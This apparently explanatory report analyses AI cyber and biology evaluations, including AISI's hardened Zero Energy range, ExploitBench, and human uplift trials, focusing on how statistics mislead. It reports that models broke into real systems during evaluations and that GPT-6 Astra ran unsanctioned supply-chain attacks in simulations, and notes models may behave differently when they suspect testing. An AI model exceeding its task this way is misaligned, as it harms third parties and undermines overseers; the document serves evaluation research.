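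A high score on isolated challenges is weak evidence about performance in harder settings. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on isolated challenges in network attack and 85% on those in finding and exploiting flaws. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. On AISI's hardened range, Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The two models therefore differed by 6 and 15 percentage points on the isolated challenges and by 100 points on the hardened range.

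Part of the reason is that small differences in reliability multiply over a long attack. The isolated challenges were also close to saturation.

### Kimi K3 and exploits for known flaws

The second setting uses flaws in real software. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to release it for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which the model has to develop a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

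| | Average score | Flaws exploited to the most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76% | 20 of 41, on average |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 |

The average score includes partial credit. According to TechInformed, ExploitBench grades 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker likes. A journalist could therefore report either that Kimi K3 was almost half as good as the leaders or that it never did what the leaders did half the time. The first description is more relevant to a skilled hacker who could complete the attack without the model, and the second to an attacker who relies on the model for everything.

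UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a 91% chance after gaining 400 points. The other models' positions came from tests of several kinds of hacking, but Kimi K3's came from ExploitBench alone, so the two bodies gave it a wider error bar. Even so, results on 41 flaws in one program are weak evidence of overall ability, because a model may be much better at other kinds of hacking.

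The comparison also doesn't measure what a member of the public could have done with each model. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An amateur might well have got more help from Kimi K3, even though it was the weaker model.

ExploitBench soon stopped distinguishing between the best models. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the same model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have seen published discussions of the older ones in training.

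### A network with a planted route

AISI's earlier ranges, including "The Last Ones", are small, undefended networks in which the attacker starts with initial access. Their designers deliberately left a route to the goal, but reaching it takes more steps than in the first two settings.

Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

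That is a fair reading of one success, but these results don't clearly separate models that can finish from models that cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in April and never finished. A model with a 10% chance of finishing each run would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

Kimi K3 took over a whole network but did not fully exploit a single flaw in ExploitBench, so a model can succeed in one setting without having succeeded in the one before it. The weaknesses planted in a range can be much easier to exploit than Chrome, which Google has spent years securing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved multi-step challenges in one suite but had no verified successes in a harder one, FrontierCyber.

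### Zero Energy

AISI designed its newest range, Zero Energy, to have no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research systems are separate. Its defences include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators.

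The models started with network access but no login credentials. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and AISI gave them no further instructions.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

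AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This behaviour is better evidence of ability on unfamiliar networks than the 100% result is, because a model that can only follow known methods would struggle wherever those methods don't work.

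GPT-5.6 Sol's zero is less conclusive. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### How the conditions affected the result

Most of the conditions below come from caveats that Zorz took from AISI's technical report. The second column is a judgement about each condition's likely effect.

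| Condition | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | raised it |
| No security team responding | raised it |
| Setup error that gave extra internal access | raised it |
| One built-in Windows protection switched off for technical reasons | raised it |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | raised it, compared with a company that updates promptly |
| Small network with no cloud systems | unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
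| No real users | unclear, with nobody to deceive and nobody to notice |
| No internet access | lowered it |
| No human helping the model | lowered it |

AISI had meant the models to break in from outside and then move through the network, but the setup error let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer ones. Thesis9 explains that the models effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. Real attackers often do get a foothold, but the test can't show how often these models would get one by themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

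An attack on a real company has to succeed in three stages, so

**Chance of success = chance of getting in × chance of taking over from there × chance that nobody stops it**

where each chance assumes that the earlier stages went well. Zero Energy is mainly a test of the middle term. Suppose a model gets into 30% of companies, can take over 90% of those networks, and goes unstopped half the time. Its overall success rate is 13.5%, even though an evaluator who tested only the middle stage would report 90%.

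Zero Energy has no defenders, so it also hides a large difference in speed between the two models that scored 100% on it. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours, so an attack of that length would go unstopped about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4). GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, and an attack of that length would go unstopped only about 1% of the time.

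The 10% is invented, and a model that knew about the defenders might work more quietly and therefore more slowly. Irregular's isolated challenges in evading detection provide a little evidence on this. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra, the newer model, had improved at almost everything else. Zero Energy does not test the ability to evade detection.

### A floor on what?

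AISI wrote that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". It was referring to the models' ability, which could be greater than the test showed even though most of the conditions made the test easier. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, and a model that scores the maximum of 100% by winning every run might also beat a harder network.

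The floor doesn't apply to success against real companies. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate against a network with an alert security team could be far below 100%, and AISI's statement doesn't imply otherwise. A reader who sees "100%" and "a floor" together could easily but mistakenly conclude that the model will break into any company at least as reliably as it broke into the one in the test.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network 11 times. These results are compatible because each organisation decides for itself how much protection makes a target "hardened". AISI itself could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than "The Last Ones".

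### From the test to the "Critical" rating

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking, the highest level, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

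Only the first definition mentions real-world systems, so a simulation can satisfy the second. The Zero Energy result fits the second definition well, although the setup error left the target less hardened than AISI intended. OpenAI had already announced the rating for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two weeks before AISI published. AISI therefore provided independent support for OpenAI's rating, which is valuable because a company has reasons to rate its own model too low (to avoid restrictions) or too high (to impress customers).

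OpenAI released the model despite its "Critical" rating, which describes the model without its safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI tightened the safeguards for the public version and kept a more permissive version for approved security professionals. OpenAI reported that in its cyber jailbreak tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

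### The official response

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as AISI's results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main conclusions. The agency warned that the result is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It also considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

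The NCSC didn't say how large the proportion is, and it couldn't have estimated it from 12 runs on one network. Its advice doesn't depend on the number. It told organisations to take whatever they can off the internet, to install security updates within hours instead of days, and to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is out of date. It also expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. If they trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated in July, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June.

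### Five hours and five months

Many newspapers chose a different number. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report, said the model took just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The headline of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives only the five hours. The Polish technology site Benchmark.pl used both figures in its headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), roughly "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it".

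The experts took five months, or about 3,650 hours, to build the test, nearly 700 times as long as the model took to pass it. Thesis9 objects that this ratio doesn't show that the model is faster than the experts, because building a test and passing it are different tasks. A teacher may need a week to write a maths exam that a good student finishes in an hour, but that doesn't make the student better at maths. The useful comparison would be with the time human hackers need to break into the same network, like AISI's estimate of 20 hours for "The Last Ones".

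The five-hour run was also the fastest of 12. Benchmark.pl's headline uses "ChatGPT", the name of the public product, for a pre-release model that AISI tested with its safeguards off. Its phrase "British security" sounds like the defences of a real institution, but Zero Energy belongs to a fictional company.

The five months is still informative. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports, and the UK's AI minister said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. If a range takes five months to build, models' time horizons will about double in that time, at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February. Designers therefore have to plan for models well beyond the current ones, and in this case they didn't make the range hard enough.

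### Is success in a test the same as risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), then at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers too often present a model's success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of danger. They divide a risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it doesn't cover the other factors that affect frequency or how bad the consequences will be.

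How often attackers use a model also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little expertise and helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible and how many people it brings into crime.

Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. A separate industry count fell sharply that year after a provider of free web addresses closed. Apparently, difficulty writing emails had never held the criminals back. Some scammers may even prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people answer them. A test of how convincingly a model writes would then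 be a poor measure of how much it helps scammers.

The argument is strong, but it dates from a time when models were much worse at hacking, so events in 2026 are a good test of it. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, officials still saw no rise in the exploitation of flaws to match the surge in discoveries (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). For most of the year, then, models' hacking ability grew very quickly but observed harm did not, much as Lukošiūtė and Swanda would have predicted.

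That changed on 24 November, when the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though it gave no figure. This and the earlier statement could both be true, because criminals may have started using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The NCSC's analysts may also have become better at recognising AI's involvement.

The details only partly support the 2025 argument. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were using ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They gained speed, scale and lower costs, which are among the factors that Lukošiūtė and Swanda said would drive adoption. The attackers' choice of tools also makes Kimi K3's one success in ten a better guide to the attacks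 of late 2026 than GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve in twelve. But the two researchers had rated the use of AI assistants in hacking as only a moderate risk, partly because they saw limited advantages for attackers, and that rating now looks out of date.

### When the test reached real companies

The July break-in at Hugging Face was one of several. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods. AISI also had an incident during a routine cyber evaluation.

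These incidents from four developers show that models' hacking skills can work outside simulations. They also expose a gap in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework, which starts from an adversary who decides to misuse a model. In these cases, the people running the models had asked them only to complete an evaluation. An estimate of how often AI causes harm therefore has to include accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

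But the incidents can't show how likely a model is to break into a real company, because nobody has published the denominator. A rate would be

**Incident rate = runs in which a model entered a real system / runs in which it could have**

Five such runs would be a rate of 10% if models had a way to reach outside systems in 50 runs, and 0.01% if they had one in 50,000. The numerator is uncertain too, because a developer can count only the break-ins that somebody notices, and the public hears only of those that somebody discloses. The four affected developers can't be turned into a rate either, because the number of developers with equally good logs is unknown. A developer that reports no incidents may have safer models or may not have looked for break-ins.

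In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI returned to simulation to try to measure how often models go out of bounds during a cyber evaluation and attack software that other people rely on. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete the evaluation, but it carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

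The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, is accurate and includes the denominator. But 29.2% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this in real evaluations, because AISI chose scenarios in which such an attack was possible and switched off the filters meant to block it. A model may also act differently if it suspects that nothing around it is real. The comparison between the three models is more reliable than the rate, since all of them faced the same kind of test. To calculate a rate for real evaluations, developers would have to count the runs in which a model could have left the test environment but didn't.

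## Comparisons with people: expert scores and uplift ratios

Evaluators usually report hacking results as the share of tasks the model solved, but they often report biology results as a comparison with people. The comparison depends as much on how well the people did as on how well the model did.

### Better than which experts?

In the summary of its Trends Report, AISI wrote that models exceed its expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same test, by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions and up to 90% on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. These percentages are relative to the experts' scores, which were 38% on the questions and 44% on troubleshooting. The best models therefore scored about 61% on the questions (38 × 1.6) and about 83% on troubleshooting, where AISI gives the lead as "almost 90%" in the main text.

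The lead was 23 percentage points on the questions and about 39 on troubleshooting, though many readers will take "60% better" to mean a lead of 60 points.

A low baseline makes a relative lead look bigger. In its model report, Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22.1%. That is a relative lead of 160%, compared with 60% in AISI's result, even though the model in AISI's result had the higher score. A high baseline limits how large the lead can be. Experts scored 64% on one of AISI's image-based troubleshooting tasks, so even a perfect score would be a relative lead of only 56%.

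The baseline depends on who counts as an expert. AISI used people with PhDs in relevant topics or equivalent professional experience, such as at least four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy background may know a lot about dangerous pathogens but have little recent experience fixing failed experiments. If many of the experts had that background, the 44% for troubleshooting understates what working laboratory scientists know. Specialty also matters, because a PhD covers a narrow field. But a good match doesn't guarantee a high score, since the virologists who averaged 22.1% were answering questions matched to their specialties.

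Experts also do worse if they have to hurry or work alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used expert scores from people who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, as they could in a real laboratory. If five people each know the answer to 38% of questions, and their knowledge is independent, at least one of them knows the answer to 91% of questions (1 − 0.62⁵). Colleagues' knowledge overlaps, so the true figure would be lower, but a team could well outscore a model that did better than each member alone.

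Time limits can favour people as well. Anthropic compares its models with 57 people whom the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested on RNA sequence design. The people had two to three hours and the models had a million tokens. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological) estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the models' resources, because a million tokens cost $50 and a scientist in this field costs $150 to $250 an hour. The models might have scored higher with a budget closer to what the people cost.

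### Three ways to compare two groups

An uplift trial replaces the expert baseline with a control group. If a share p₀ of the control group succeeds, and a share p₁ of the people with AI, there are three common ways to compare them:

**Risk difference = p₁ − p₀**

**Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀**

**Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]**

Statisticians use "risk" for the chance of any outcome, including a good one. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of success means odds of 0.25.

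AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery (producing a working virus from genetic material). The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI gave no success rate for either group alongside this figure. The table shows what this odds ratio would mean at three assumed success rates for the control group.

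| Success without AI (assumed) | Success with AI | Range from the interval | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 5% to 14% | 7 points | 4.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 34 points | 2.7 |
| 60% | 88% | 81% to 92% | 28 points | 1.5 |

AISI's figure fits a control rate of either 2% or 60%, and a biosecurity official would want to respond to these two situations very differently. At 2%, more than nine in ten novices would still fail with AI. At 60%, most novices could already write the protocol from what is on the internet, so taking the AI away would not solve the problem.

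Reporting "4.7 times the odds" as "4.7 times as likely" would be nearly right if the control group's success rate were 2%. At 20%, it would imply that 94% of people with AI succeed, and at 60%, it would imply an impossible 282%.

Researchers have good reasons to use odds ratios anyway. The standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them, and unlike risk ratios, they give the same size of effect whether someone counts successes or failures. In the last row of the table, AI makes success 1.5 times as likely, but it also cuts failures from 40% to 12%, a factor of 3.2. The odds ratio is the product of the two (1.46 × 3.2 ≈ 4.7). With risk ratios, someone could play the result down by quoting the 1.5 or play it up by quoting the 3.2.

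The pass mark also affects all three measures. AISI grades protocols out of 10 and treats those scoring below 5 as infeasible because they lack at least one essential component. Suppose scores average 3 without AI and 5 with it, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. With a pass mark of 5, 16% pass without AI and 50% with it, so the risk ratio is 3.2 and the difference is 34 points. If the pass mark is raised to 7 and the scores stay the same, 2% pass without AI and 16% with it, so the risk ratio rises to 7 and the difference shrinks to 14 points.

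### When nobody in the control group succeeds

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure, the uplift ratio:

**Uplift ratio = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone**

If performance means the share of people who succeed, the uplift ratio is the risk ratio. It becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds and someone with AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and recommend the highest level of scrutiny.

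The warning makes sense if the control group is large, but in a small group, zero successes may be due to chance. If 5% of novices can do a task unaided, a control group of ten will have no successes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that past studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, often had too few participants or lacked a needed control. They recommend making a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a ratio of 5. By the usual formula, that takes about 80 people in each group if the rise is from 5% to 25%, but about 225 if it is from 2% to 10%, which is also a ratio of 5.

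They also want every study to test the model alone, people alone, and people using the model. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the people using the model contributed anything or just passed on its answers.

### Novices on eight biology tests

Zhang and colleagues collected all of these comparisons. Their participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, all on a computer ("in silico"). Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects like English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. The longest task took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

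According to the abstract, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The results section shows that the 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were about three and a half times as likely to be right, though they still got most questions wrong. Describing the odds ratio as "times more accurate" exaggerates the effect only slightly, because correct answers were rare.

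The average hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Score without AI | Score with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment task (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61 points | 4.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31 points | 4.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 23 points | 5.4 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −5 points | 0.9 |
| "Evasion" task (coding) | 0% | 0% | 0 points | undefined |

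The fragment task shows the most uplift when it is measured as a difference between scores, while the Virology Capabilities Test shows the most when it is measured as a ratio. Zhang and colleagues list 15 participants for each coding task, and the two fragment scores exactly match one success among six people in the control group and seven among nine in the other group. If those were the actual counts, one more success in the control group would have cut the ratio from 4.7 to 2.3.

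On Long-Form Virology, AI made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. This explanation is plausible, so providing the paper may have removed most of the uplift. They also accidentally left a required instruction out of the task, and graded people on fewer criteria than they used for the models.

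Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They scored 41.3% against 31.0% on the pathogen test and 27.7% against 22.2% on the virology test, but lost on molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts had. The scores of novices without AI hardly improved as they worked, so extra time was not much use to people who didn't know the subject. Experts might have benefited more from it, perhaps enough to close the 5.5-point gap on the virology test.

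The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, about twice the score of novices using such models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. The uplift ratio of 4.16 therefore partly measures how much a small group of people trusted chatbots in 2025, and it could rise even if the models didn't improve.

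The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The test had 18 questions, so that lead is about one question. Some participants had found questions from this test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Low motivation among participants without AI may have inflated the uplift. The researchers paid most participants by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and participants knew which group they were in. Someone with a film degree and no AI has little reason to keep working on a virology question for 90 minutes. A person who wanted to make a weapon would presumably try harder.

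Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from written comments, which an AI system sorted into categories. It counts everyone who never mentioned such difficulty, including anyone who had trouble but didn't write about it. About a quarter of those with AI mentioned a refusal at least once. The sorting also found refusals in the comments of 22% of the control group, who were not allowed to use the models, so it was probably not very accurate.

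### Trials with trained biologists

In the first well-known trials of this kind, in 2024, RAND and OpenAI each compared how well people could plan a biological attack with and without AI. Neither found a statistically significant effect, but both tested models that are now very out of date.

Anthropic later ran several smaller trials. In one design, which it describes on its Frontier Red Team page, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

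For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
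| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

A control group of six had only the internet. Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than the control group's, but gives the size of the difference only between the groups that had AI.

Mythos Preview improved the protocols, but nobody produced a complete one with or without it, and the best one written with it had two critical failures. The success rate was therefore zero in both groups, so the risk ratio is undefined. Zero successes among 12 people is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, by the same exact binomial method that gives the lower limit for 12 successes in 12 runs.

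Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift ratios are comparable across studies that measure performance in different ways. These results complicate that claim, because the size of the improvement depends on whether graders count failures or correct steps. Mythos Preview cut critical failures by 35% compared with Opus 4.6, but if graders had counted the steps that people got right, the average would have risen by only 20%, from 11.4 to 13.7.

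Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. If all 18 possible critical failures are equally likely and independent, fewer than 1% of protocols avoid every one at an average of 4.3, compared with 15% (0.9¹⁸) at an average of 1.8. A modest-looking improvement in the average could therefore mean that about one person in seven, rather than almost no one, writes a protocol without a critical failure. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

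The table also seems to show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than the older Opus 4.5. The difference may only reflect the trial conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the other groups had three. It may also be due to chance, since each group had ten people.

Anthropic called a second task an "uplift trial", although all ten participants had the model and there was no control group to measure uplift against. The participants had to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and the result was outside experts' opinion of how much the model had helped.

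Control groups are also getting harder to set up. Zhang and colleagues had to tell theirs to use a special search tab because ordinary Google results now include AI answers. Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, which keeps results from different years comparable. But those results include all the help AI has added since 2023, not just what the newest model adds to the tools people already have.

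### The newest model reports

Anthropic's late-2026 reports include some very large estimates of how much models help people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a planning exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.

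Since 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made people about 7.5 times as fast. But that figure comes from people imagining what would have happened without the model, and people can badly misjudge their own performance on such tasks. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were correct about 45% of the time.

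The time was also saved on plans that would probably fail. No plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the company's next biology threshold, but wants to know what result would have shown that it had.

The CB-2 threshold concerns help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, while CB-1 concerns help with known ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, and its summary explains the decision without giving an uplift figure. Omitting the figure may be wise given how small the trials are, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

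### Hacking trials with people

Controlled trials of hacking uplift are rare. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the best one, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, and about half of them, chosen at random, were given AI chatbots.

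On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

This does not show that the chatbots were useless. Suppose 48% of 40 novices with AI succeeded, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 percentage points, so the result would be consistent with no effect or a very large one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should first set a limit and then test whether the effect is smaller than it.

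An increase of 18 percentage points is also hard to interpret without the two completion rates. A rise from 2% to 20% would give a risk ratio of 10, while a rise from 50% to 68% would give a ratio of 1.4. AISI's figure of 4.7 for viral recovery is in a different unit and is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell from these two figures whether AI helped more with biology or with hacking.

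Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so if AI helped some weaker novices to finish slowly, the novice ratio would understate how much faster the others became. Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

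RAND later concluded that people without any expertise can now solve all of these challenges, based on a test of Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The conclusion is very likely right, but RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves. Because the test included no novices, it gives no uplift ratio.

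If it had, the ratio for the harder attacks would have been very large, because almost nobody in the 2025 control group completed them. The trial's results were accurate for chatbots, but by the time RAND published them in May 2026, they gave a poor idea of what novices could do.

Hacking contests have many more participants but less control over who uses AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 were human-only and 120 used AI agents. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. This gap can be reported as 27 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.6 or an odds ratio of 3.2.

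The organiser's press release on Business Wire reports that AI teams had a solve rate of 27%, against 16% for top human-only teams, and calls this a 70% improvement. It also credits AI teams with a "3.2x higher solve-rate ratio" and with 1.4 times the output across all teams, or up to 4.1 times for elite ones. The 3.2 matches the odds ratio for 73% and 46%, though that may be a coincidence. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because teams were not randomly assigned to use it. Teams that knew how to set up AI agents may already have been better at hacking.

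Other studies with people can't fill the gap. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers a 24-hour university contest where participants had an AI assistant and AI agents tried the same challenges alone. Its results can be used to compare people using AI with AI alone, but not with people working without AI. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single student with no hacking experience.

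Most public hacking figures therefore measure models working alone, and can't be compared with biology ratios such as 4.7 times the odds. To turn its 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks into an uplift ratio, AISI would need to know how often attackers would succeed at those tasks without the model. If attackers handed the work to the model, the ratio would be 1.04 for experts who already succeed 70% of the time and 73 for novices who succeed 1% of the time.

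## From screen to laboratory: one trial with several possible headlines

Most of the biology figures so far measure written answers and plans, but making a virus also requires work in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with that work. The trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, but most of its other results favour AI, so a journalist could have taken a very different headline from the same paper.

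### The trial and its results

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, knew the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and could try as often as they liked.

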